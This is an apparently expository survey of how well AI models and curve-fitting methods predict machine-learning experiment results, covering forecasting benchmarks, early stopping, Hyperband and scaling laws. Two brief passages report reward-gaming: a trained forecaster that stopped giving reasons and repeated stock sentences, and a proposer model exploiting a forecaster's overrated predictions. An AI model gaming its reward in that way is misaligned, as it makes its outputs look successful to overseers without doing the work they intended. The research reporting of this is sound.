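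Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608. Predicting the best score so far gives a slightly lower error, 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated some of the experiments and estimated that the noise floor is at least 0.211. AI models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this floor, or about 43% of the gap between 0.561 and the floor. Their best error is therefore about 0.41.

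Predictions with an error of 0.41 may be less useful than they appear, because the scale depends on an average that includes early changes in a project. These changes are often large, and they remain in the average after the researcher has moved on to small refinements. The test also excludes experiments that failed to run or that the Coder did not carry out properly, so correctly predicting a failure does not improve the score.

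Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the errors of models released since GPT-4 Turbo, with its ends fixed in advance at the last-score rule's error and the noise floor. The curve therefore assumes that models will eventually predict almost as well as anyone could, and the data determine only when. Any steady progress would have produced a date, and the early errors could look much the same if models level off at an error of 0.35.

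The target may be unreachable, because closing 90% of the gap means an error of about 0.25 and the true noise floor could be higher than that. The 0.211 figure is only a lower limit for the floor, since it leaves out the variation from the Coder implementing the same description in slightly different ways. Progress could also be faster than the curve implies. The compute multiplier on TasteVal began to rise much faster in December 2025, and a smooth curve fitted to several years of models would be slow to reflect a similar acceleration in prediction. October 2030 is best read as a projection that assumes a gradual trend continues all the way to the floor.

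### Which results help with choosing and which with replacing

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs that AI agents had already written. Each model received the code of two programs for the same task, with a written report on the data, and predicted which program would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2, the better of the two models tested, was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. The table compares this test with the others.

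| Test | What the forecaster sees | What it predicts | Best result | Result without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Summaries of two published methods | Which wins on more benchmarks | 77% | 0–50% |
| Mule and colleagues | Summaries of two methods | Which scores higher on one leaderboard | 77% | 0–50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Code of two programs and a report on the data | Which scores higher | 61.5% | 50% |
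| Bansal and colleagues | A program, its score and a proposed change | The new score | R² of 0.49 | R² of 0 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A proposed experiment and the results before it | The new score | Error of about 0.41 | Error of 0.56 |

The bell-curve assumption allows a rough comparison between the measures. A forecaster with a correlation of r orders a share ½ + arcsin(r)/π of pairs correctly (with the angle in radians). Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 75% of pairs, close to the 77% for the system that Wen and colleagues trained. DeepSeek-V3.2's 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. The experiments were different, though, so this doesn't show which forecaster is better.

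All five tests are relevant to choosing experiments, where a forecaster only has to choose better than the researcher otherwise would. The pair tests are weaker evidence about ranking long lists than they seem. When Zheng and colleagues asked for rankings of several programs at once, the rank correlation was about 0.23, and the model put the best program first only 31% of the time.

The tests that ask for a score are the relevant ones for replacing experiments, and the errors on them are still too large. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, so even perfect rescaling would leave a typical error of √0.51, or 0.71 standard deviations, while many of the ideas changed the score by less than 0.25. Mistakes also accumulate when one decision builds on another. If a researcher accepted ten predicted directions, each with an 82% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all ten would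 be right only 14% of the time.

The experiments in these two tests were also short. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and a typical TasteVal experiment takes an hour or two of computing. Skipping a weeks-long training run would save far more time, but there is much less evidence about how well anyone can predict the result of such a run from its description.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns calibration. Suppose two forecasters both predict the direction of results correctly 82% of the time. The first is 82% accurate on every kind of idea, while the second is 98% accurate on the half it is confident about and 66% accurate on the rest. A researcher could skip the experiments in the second forecaster's confident half with few mistakes, but couldn't identify a similarly safe group to skip using the first. Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for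 ideas with larger effects, but a researcher learns the size of an effect only by running the experiment.

Wen, Mule, Bansal, Jaffe and their colleagues scored single answers and did not test stated probabilities. Zheng and colleagues asked for a confidence with each choice and found that accuracy rose with it. They call this robust calibration, but the same pattern would appear if a model were right only 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. The two models they tested also date from 2025. In the natural sciences, the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested could not identify which of their predictions were reliable. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects a range for each prediction, but only after the forecaster has seen the first fifth of the run. None of these studies measures how often today's best models are wrong when they are most confident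 and have only a description, which a lab would need to know to decide which experiments to skip.

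## Whether longer thinking or more data improves predictions

If a good enough thinker could skip most experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then more thinking should improve a forecaster's predictions even without new results. If Kelly is right that thought can't supply missing data, extra thinking should soon stop helping, while more results should help a lot. Researchers can test these predictions on AI models by varying thinking and data separately. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and researchers can choose which past results to include in the prompt.

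### The same model with and without records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, made the most direct comparison. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 GPU-hours to run. Some settings involve training a language model from scratch, some involve improving a trained one, and one involves speeding up text generation. Each record describes a change to the setting's standard procedure and the gain or loss it produced. The forecaster, usually Claude Opus 5, is given a proposed change and predicts its gain, with or without past records in its prompt.

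Wang and colleagues varied the predicting model's thinking effort and the number of records it received in the setting that trains OLMo3-100M, a small language model. Without records, raising effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding 320 records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.892. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the model ordered about 72%, 73% and 86% of pairs of changes correctly. The test included only 160 changes, so chance could explain the small gain from effort but is unlikely to explain the large gain from records.

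Records helped in all five settings where Wang and colleagues tested them this way, raising the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. The table also shows a simple method that does no reasoning and predicts the median gain of the past changes with the most similar descriptions.

| Setting | Records | Look-up only | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
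| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Improving a model's mathematics | 180 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Improving a model's programming | 34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up text generation | 457 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Look-up, a crude use of local data, beat Opus 5 without records in every setting except the one with only 34 records. For OLMo3-100M, it did so even when Opus 5 ran at its highest effort. But Opus 5 with records beat look-up in every setting, so reasoning also helps when records are available.

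Records from other settings helped less. In a separate test on five settings that train small language models, Opus 5 predicted results in each setting after seeing 244 records from the other four and none from that setting. Its average correlation rose from 0.628 without records to 0.729 with them, while look-up reached only 0.36.

Past results can mislead a forecaster who doesn't understand why they came out as they did. For example, look-up wrongly predicted that a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training), would improve the loss of the model Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings. But Nanochat's standard procedure already used Muon, and the variant made the loss worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the loss would worsen by 0.035.

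The records improved rankings more than predictions of size. With records from other settings, the average error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, and it rose in one of the five settings. With OLMo3-100M's own records, it fell from 0.0293 to 0.0203. That is still a large error for a prediction meant to replace the measurement, because it is nearly four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the standard procedure.

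The comparison also does not account for compute. Based on the average OLMo3-100M run, producing the 320 records took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while running the 160 test changes took about 2,900. Collecting the records just to avoid those 160 runs would have used about twice the compute it saved, though a laboratory can reuse the records for many later predictions. Extra reasoning uses far less compute than collecting records, so even a small improvement from it may be worthwhile.

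### Where longer thinking helped

Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning effort. They tested each model from its lowest effort setting to its highest, without giving it any past records. R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. By the bell-curve rule, Opus 5.5's favourite idea would achieve 70% of the best idea's gain at the highest setting, up from 59% at the lowest. The estimates are noisy, and only GPT-6 Astra's improvement is clearly above zero, though Opus 5.5's nearly is.

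With more effort, Opus 5.5's correlation rose by about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for Opus 5 in the OLMo3-100M test. The newer model may reason better. Reasoning may also help more on its tasks, because they are small data-science programs and the forecaster sees all the code. Bansal and colleagues didn't test the effect of past records, so their result doesn't show that effort helps more than data.

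Zheng and colleagues found that thinking and information helped about equally. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two programs 55.9% of the time when it answered at once and 61.3% when it reasoned first. When it reasoned without the written report on the data, it scored 56.7%. With an irrelevant report it scored 56.8%, so the report's content mattered, not its length. Researchers can get this kind of information without training runs by looking more closely at data they already have, so the result gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support.

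*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) suggests that new data improves predictions more than longer thinking does. In its test, the forecaster saw 1,000 pairs of programs written by AI agents and predicted which program in each pair would lead to the better score after further work. More reasoning and more past results from the same project both helped, but GPT-5 was still right only about 65% of the time without running anything. Having Claude Opus 4.8 weigh the arguments of three leading models raised this to 69%. When GPT-5 had five minutes to run small trials on one GPU, it was right 78.5% of the time, and four hours raised that only to 84%.

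Foster and colleagues also read the forecasters' reasoning. Forecasts that cited at least five past scores were right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for those that cited none. Some of that gap may arise because pairs with many relevant past results are easier to judge. Forecasts that argued from the design of the model were right slightly less often than those that didn't.

### Training on outcomes and training on arguments

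A forecaster can also learn from past results through further training, which changes the model itself instead of its prompt. In the test by Wen and colleagues, training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51% to 77%. They also tried training it on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote several arguments for each pair of methods, and they discarded those that reached the wrong answer and trained it on one of the rest. Accuracy was 48.0% when they picked the argument at random and 47.8% when a model picked it.

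Wen and colleagues suspect that the arguments were unsound, because GPT-4.1 was barely better than chance at the start. This is plausible, since with only two possible answers, a worthless argument reaches the right one half the time and survives the filter. The same method has worked in mathematics, where a bad argument rarely leads to the right number. So the failure shows that GPT-4.1 had little good reasoning to learn from, and a model that started out better might gain more.

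Training on outcomes helps some models more than others. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% when trained on the same data as GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues think GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

Mule and colleagues got a similar result. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 57.7% to 61.1%, while their much smaller model, trained on outcomes, reached 77.1%. The same small model scored 37.5% after training on explanations from papers and 25.5% after training on arguments written by GPT-5. The comparison is uneven because there were only 170 explanations from papers and over 10,000 outcomes.

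Mule and colleagues then rewarded both versions for correct predictions, which raised their accuracy to about 71% and 69%. They trained a third version with the rewards alone. Partway through training it stopped giving reasons, and when they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. It still scored 73%, so it had learned from the outcomes rather than from reasoning about them.

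### What skipping runs does to later predictions

Today's forecasters improve most with records of earlier experiments, so skipping an experiment also deprives later predictions of data. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* shows what can happen when the records stop growing. Its team, which overlaps with Wang's, trained one model to propose changes and rewarded it according to the gains that a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted. GPT-6 Sol started with 100 real records.

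When the team added no more records, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at ordering pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, as the proposals became unlike anything in the records. With regular additions from new runs, accuracy was still 61% at the end. The team also had GPT-6 Sol score one set of proposals twice. It ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, so the difference wasn't due to one set being harder.

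Much of the damage came from a few bad predictions. The original records contained nothing about changing how much text Nanochat processes between parameter updates. GPT-6 Sol expected one such change to help, but it did harm. By the middle of training, that change made up 79% of the Nanochat proposals. In the version with new runs, the team tested seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then predicted the harm almost exactly.

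This is a severe test because the training rewards the proposer for finding ideas that the forecaster overrates. An ordinary laboratory's ideas would drift more slowly, but they would still drift because researchers move on to things nobody has tried.

New records can also mislead. In a variant where the team chose runs at random, one change to an OLMo model happened to improve the loss by 1.4% on a single task. GPT-6 Sol then began to favour that change, although it made results worse on average in the tasks kept for testing. Running the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest worked better, because those runs exposed its errors before the proposer could exploit them.

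Researchers can skip some runs without depriving a forecaster of much useful data, because a result that matches a confident, well-founded prediction adds little to the records. But it is hard to tell which runs are safe to skip. GPT-6 Sol's prediction about Nanochat would have looked like a good reason to skip the run, and it was wrong.

### Whether better thinkers would need fewer records

Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably object that all these tests cover current models, which may reason far less well than later ones. Their claim is about a better thinker, while raising the effort setting only makes the same model think for longer, and more time may not make up for weaker reasoning.

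Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model does not make up for missing records. They gave 13 models the same OLMo3-100M test, with and without the same 320 records. The correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without the records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them. Their conclusion holds for these 13 models, but without records the best model's correlation was almost 1 higher than the worst's, a much larger difference than the records made for Opus 5. The best model without records also did nearly as well as the weakest with them. Better models therefore make up for some missing data, and in Bansal and colleagues' test only the stronger models benefited from thinking longer.

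Increasing model size alone seems to improve predictions less. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters, and accuracy improved little beyond 30 billion. DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons before it answers, was more accurate than any of them.

A model that ranks 160 untried changes well after reading 320 old results is getting more out of existing data, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. People still disagree about how few old results a much better reasoner would need, and whether it could manage with results from quite different experiments.

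A laboratory could settle much of this with an experiment. It would choose a fixed set of unpublished records and a fixed set of later experiments to predict, including some unlike anything in the records. It would repeat those experiments with several seeds to find the noise floor. Each new generation of models would then predict the results using, say, 0, 20, 80 and 320 of the same records. Wang and colleagues' comparison of 13 models is a partial version, but it doesn't follow successive generations or vary the number of records.

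If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each generation of models should need fewer records to reach a given accuracy, and scores with few or no records should keep rising towards the noise floor. If next year's model did as well with 80 records as this year's does with 320, three quarters of the 320 runs would have been unnecessary for predicting at that level. If Kelly is right, scores for each number of records should level off well short of the noise floor, and only more records should raise them.

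Newer models have also been trained on more published research, so a better score without records might come from knowledge instead of reasoning. An AI company could check this by comparing versions of one model trained on the same text but with different amounts of reasoning training.

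## Predicting how a training run ends from how it begins

Learning-curve extrapolation uses the start of a training run to predict the rest. Researchers can then stop runs that will probably end badly.

### Fitting a curve and projecting its end

The loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common formula for this is a power law plus a constant:

L(t) = a + b × t^(−c)

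Here t is the amount of training so far, and a is the level that the loss would approach if training never ended. The loss starts above that level by an amount that depends on b, and c determines how fast the gap closes. A program looks for the values of a, b and c that best fit the losses so far, then uses them to predict the loss at the end of the run.

Suppose run A will last 16,000 steps, and its loss is 3.90 after 1,000 steps, 3.50 after 2,000 and 3.30 after 4,000. With t in thousands of steps, the curve 3.1 + 0.8/t passes through all three points and predicts a final loss of 3.15. Each doubling of training lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, so the two remaining doublings should lower it by 0.10 and 0.05.

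Run B has losses of 4.000, 3.649 and 3.400 at the same steps. It is 0.10 behind A at step 4,000, but its progress slows less. Its curve, 2.8 + 1.2/√t, crosses A's at about step 10,000 and ends at 3.10. A researcher who stopped whichever run was behind at step 4,000 would stop B, the better run, while one who fitted curves would keep it. But if chance had raised B's loss at step 4,000 by 0.02, the same curve fitting would predict a final loss of 3.17, and the second researcher would stop B too.

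A forecast therefore needs a measure of uncertainty. Many combinations of a, b and c fit the early losses almost equally well, and the spread of the final losses they predict shows how far off the forecast could be. Suppose A has finished at 3.15, and the forecast for B is a bell curve centred on 3.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. B then has an 89% chance of beating A. A third run with a forecast of 3.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06 has only a 0.6% chance of beating A, so stopping it is safe. With a standard deviation of 0.10, its chance would be about 7%, and a researcher who stops only runs with less than a 5% chance would let it continue.

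Real curves don't always follow the formula. Zhao and colleagues show a run in which a tiny language model's loss fell by 1.51 between 4% and 8% of training, and by 1.54 between 8% and 16%. No power law that levels off passes through those three points. If every later doubling had also lowered the loss by 1.54, the run would have ended at about 3.1, but it ended at 5.14. Claude Opus 5 predicted 4.98 when it could read the run's settings as well as the curve, and it noted that a model with a single layer can't reach a very low loss. Its average error over the rest of the run was 13 times as large when it saw only the curve.

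### Rules that compare runs

Several stopping rules don't fit a curve. The simplest form of the median rule stops a run if its loss is higher than the median loss of earlier runs at the same step. If five earlier runs had losses of 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 at step 4,000, the rule stops a new run whose loss is 3.55, because the median is 3.5. The rule assumes that a run in the worse half at that step won't end up the best.

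Successive halving starts many runs, trains each of them briefly and drops the worse half. It then doubles the training of the survivors, and repeats this until one run is left. With 16 runs that would each take 16 hours in full, it works like this:

| Round | Runs still training | Hours each has trained by the end of the round | Hours of training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
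| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 hours of training instead of 256, if the remaining runs can resume where they paused. But the method finds the best run only if that run is in the top eight after one hour, the top four after two, the top two after four, and first after eight. The review *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that successive halving depends on the ranking staying much the same from round to round.

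Runs that end close together or improve slowly need more training before the first cut is safe, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which runs those are. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) shows that two runs can be told apart once each run's distance from its final loss is sure to be no more than half the difference between the two final losses. Runs A and B end 0.05 apart, so each would have to be within 0.025 of its final loss, but at step 4,000 A is still 0.15 away and B is 0.30 away.

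Hyperband deals with this by repeating successive halving with different amounts of training before the first cut. In one example from Li and colleagues, a full run takes 81 units of training and each cut keeps about a third of the runs. The first repetition, or bracket, starts 81 runs for one unit each. The others start 27 runs for 3 units, 9 runs for 9, 6 runs for 27, and 5 runs for the full 81, so the last bracket stops no runs early. If early results are misleading, the brackets that train longer before cutting can still find a good run. Running all five brackets takes about five times as much training as running one.

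Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three image-recognition tasks, where it was over 20 times faster than training randomly chosen settings to the end. On two of the three, repeating only the most aggressive bracket did even better, so the less aggressive brackets were unnecessary there. *DEHB* (2021) notes another weakness, which is that Hyperband picks settings at random instead of using the results of earlier runs. Hyperband remains a standard method, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) teaches it alongside successive halving.

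### Predictors that learn what curves look like

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) automated decisions like the one above about run B. Their method combines 11 curve shapes, samples many combinations that fit the scores so far, and stops a run if its chance of beating the best earlier run is 5% or less. The sampling is slow. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) timed it at nearly a minute per prediction with the original settings.

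Adriaensen and colleagues replaced the sampling with LC-PFN, a neural network that learns the calculation in advance. They generated 10 million artificial learning curves, based on a prior belief about what real ones look like, and trained the network to predict a probability distribution over the rest of each curve from its start. A network trained this way is called a prior-data fitted network. LC-PFN predicts the rest of a real curve in less than a tenth of a second.

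They tested the predictor on 53 tasks, doing the training runs one after another and stopping them by the 5% rule. On 45 of the tasks, this method was two to six times as fast as running everything to the end and gave matching results. On five tasks, the speed-up was less than twofold. The method failed on the other three, probably because their curves have a bend that none of the artificial curves had. A predictor like this can be badly wrong about curve shapes that its designers did not think to include.

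Later work uses information from several runs at once. The network in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) takes as input the settings and partial curves of many runs on the same task, and helps choose which one to continue. The idea of pausing runs and resuming the promising ones goes back to *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2014). Work on these methods continues in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) and *ICICLE* (2026).

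### The Tea Leaves benchmark

Tea Leaves, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether language models can do better than these curve fitters. It contains 682 real training runs. In 150 of them a language model learns to predict text from scratch (pretraining), in 150 it trains further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), and in 150 it learns from rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). The other 232 are assorted runs shared on the website Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points and gives a range for each prediction.

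The skill score compares the forecaster's error with the error from assuming the last observed value never changes. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the last value scores 0. For the tiny model above, the last value was off by 1.24 on average and Opus 5's forecast by 0.045, so Opus 5's skill was 1 − 0.045/1.24, or 0.96. This is unusually high compared with the overall scores.

| Runs | Best language model | LC-PFN |
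|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning together | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared on Hugging Face | 0.31 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 on the combined loss curves, and LC-PFN had 0.62, a difference small enough to be luck. Opus 5 had a clearer lead, scoring 0.71 when it saw only the curve. Adding the settings and descriptions lowered its score to 0.65, so background information doesn't always help when the curve already contains most of the answer. The models improved most on LC-PFN's predictions for the runs that LC-PFN predicted poorly. On the quarter of runs that LC-PFN predicted best, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had larger errors than LC-PFN.

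Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier than losses, which makes it hard to predict them more accurately than by assuming the last value won't change. The background information raised Opus 5's skill on rewards from 0.33 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, worse than assuming no change, because it kept predicting improvements that didn't happen.

The low scores on shared runs seem to come mostly from sparse records. These runs typically have 7 measurements for each 2% of training, compared with 59 for the other runs. Zhao and colleagues removed measurements from the better records and added noise until those records resembled the shared ones. This reproduced 95% of the gap between the two groups in how well even a curve fitted with hindsight could match the runs. Laboratories could therefore make their own runs more predictable by logging measurements more often.

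No method reliably recognised runs that were about to fail, for example because the reward collapsed. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failing runs with 200 healthy ones. When a failure was only 2% of the planned training away, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test that allowed each monitor one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor, a statistical model without any language model, caught 41% of the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A researcher who stopped runs based on these alarms would miss most failures and lose some healthy runs.

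Records of other runs improved the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, leaving out any from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings). This cut its error on loss curves by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the reduction was 10%, which may be due to chance. On 11–16% of the questions, however, seeing the similar runs more than doubled the error. Letting the models work as agents, with a programming environment and a literature search, cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and never changed skill by more than 0.11.

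The curve fitters also improve when they have this information. Given the same three runs, the 2024 freeze-thaw network scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80. So on smooth loss curves, a small specialised program can match a large language model if it receives the same records. The benchmark does not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better.

### Choosing which run to continue

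A forecaster has to choose the right run to save time, and it can do so even if it predicts every loss 0.2 too low. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied this choice directly in two pilot studies.

One study replayed ten sweeps of pretraining runs from two open projects, Marin and DCLM. The forecaster used the first 20% of each of a sweep's n runs to choose m runs to continue, so the sweep took 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n of the full training budget. Continuing one run out of eight, for example, takes 30% of the budget.

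With GPT-5.6 Sol choosing, a researcher needed to continue only one run per sweep. On average, that run's final loss exceeded the best run's by at most 1% of the gap between the sweep's best and worst runs. A researcher who instead kept the runs that were ahead at 20% of training would have to continue a quarter of the Marin runs or half of the DCLM runs to do as well. Using GPT-5.6 Sol therefore took 33.5% less training than that method on Marin and 42.6% less on DCLM.

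These savings are weak evidence because Zhao and colleagues calculated them afterwards from ten sweeps, and no forecaster was significantly better than continuing whichever runs were in the lead. On the Marin sweeps, Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol but missed the 1% target even when it continued half of the runs. In the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, forecasts did not improve on continuing the leading runs.

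For the other study, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models themselves. In half of them, a code change stopped updates to the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) from step 150 of 500. The forecasters saw the curves for only the first 100 steps, before the change took effect. When given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed only in this change. Picking the run with the lower loss at step 100 was right 46% of the time.

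A forecaster who assumed that every described change does harm would also have got all 36 pairs right. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 models, some with a change that lowered the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 36 of the new pairs and Opus 5 on 35. The runs also included 18 pairs whose curves crossed after the forecast. Both models chose the wrong run in all 18 when judging by the curves alone, but the right run every time when given the descriptions. This is good evidence that knowing what a change does can correct a forecast that the early curves would mislead. But both changes involved the same mechanism and had large effects, so the results of smaller or less familiar changes may be much harder to predict.

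### When the best run starts badly

In ordinary sweeps, curves cross less often than these examples suggest. Zhao and colleagues compared the leader of each of 24 sweeps with the runs behind it at 6%, 10% and 20% of training. The trailing run ended clearly ahead in only 39 of 603 comparisons. The leader still did not finish best in 21 of 72 cases, because only one of the many trailing runs has to overtake it. When Opus 5 compared the runs directly, with their settings and descriptions, it identified 16 of the 39 cases where the trailing run ended clearly ahead, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified 10.

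The learning-rate schedule often makes the start of a run misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, so a flat early curve may only mean that the model has hardly begun to learn. On pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of what Opus 5 saw, giving it background information cut its forecasting error by about a third.

The end of the schedule can also make early results misleading. Many runs finish with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls and the loss often drops further. A run that has started its cooldown can look better halfway through than one that hasn't, even if the second will finish with a lower loss. Fitting a curve to the early losses can't account for a cooldown that hasn't begun. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the planned cooldown in the settings, but it wrongly predicted that a longer one would do harm. It was right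 on only 24% of the pairs that differed in cooldown length, while Opus 5 was right on 77%.

Some good runs are slow, like run B. A smaller learning rate or a larger model can take longer to show its advantage, and successive halving will drop such a run if it looks bad at the first cut. In fine-tuning, the loss often drops suddenly each time the model starts another pass through the data. A forecaster who has seen only part of the first pass must infer those drops from the planned number of passes. Improvement can also come very late and without warning, as in "grokking", where a model begins to succeed on new examples long after memorising its training examples.

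### How much waiting early stopping removes

Early stopping saves the most time when runs have to wait for a free machine. In the successive-halving example, it cuts the time on one machine from 256 hours to 48, a 5.3-fold speedup, and on four machines from 64 hours to 20. With 16 machines it saves no time, because all 16 runs can train at once and the winner still has to train for 16 hours. It does free machines to test other ideas, which may reduce the number of rounds needed later.

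If all six months of waiting in the ten-month project went on sweeps of ten runs, trained one after another, and the researcher could always identify the winner at 20%, the wait would fall to 28% of six months, or about 1.7 months. Most of that time would go on the first fifth of every run. Deciding at 10% would cut the wait to 1.1 months, but forecasts made that early are worse. On one subset of loss curves, LC-PFN's skill was 0.48 given 20% of the run and only 0.18 given 10%. The strongest language models' skill fell less, from about 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54.

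If the next experiment depends on a single run, there are no runs to choose between, but the researcher could still act on the forecast made 20% of the way through and let the run finish in the background as a check. This would avoid up to 80% of the wait, and it works when the decision depends on a large difference. But on the Marin pretraining runs, the forecasts of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed the later losses by 0.15 and 0.19 on average. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained, changing the seed moved the final loss by only about 0.006. A researcher looking for an improvement of 0.02 would still have to wait for the run to finish.

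## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A laboratory can also predict how a large model will turn out by training much smaller ones and extrapolating from their results. As Zhao and colleagues note, this requires a set of finished runs, whereas extrapolating a learning curve requires only the start of a single run. The forecast lets the laboratory choose the design, data and settings for a large run without doing other large runs first. The laboratory still has to do that run to get the model.

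### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's final loss to the resources used in training it. The simplest version uses only compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest of the loss equals A when C is 1, and α determines how fast it shrinks as C grows. The formula has the same shape as the one for learning curves, but each point is now the final loss of a different run.

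Suppose three models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 3.90, 3.40 and 3.10. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, or 0.6 times as much. If the pattern continues, further tenfold increases will lower it by 0.18, 0.108 and so on, for a total of 0.45. So E is 3.10 − 0.45, or 2.65, A is 1.25, and α is 0.22. The law predicts a loss of 2.92 for a fourth run with 1,000 units. The three small runs together use 111 units, about a ninth of the fourth run's compute.

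Small errors in the measured losses produce larger errors in predictions for larger runs. If chance had raised the third loss by 0.01, to 3.11, the same method would have predicted 2.94 for the fourth run. For a run with a million units, it would have predicted 2.755 instead of 2.708, an error of almost 0.05. Laboratories therefore fit the formula to many more than three runs.

### The 2020 law and its correction

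Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow. They used these trends to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, and concluded that most of it should go to the model. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.4 times as many parameters but be trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, laboratories built ever larger models and trained many of them on about 300 billion tokens.

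Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. One of their methods was to fit a law with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

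L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, of which 0.05 comes from the limited number of parameters and 0.25 from the limited amount of text. Training on more text would therefore have reduced the loss far more than adding parameters. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher's training had used. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and the model clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

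Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier mistake on a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, given small models too long a warmup, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to each model size. These flaws in training and measurement distorted the trend across the small runs and led to bad recommendations. The 2020 law still fitted those runs well, so nobody could have discovered the problem from the fit.

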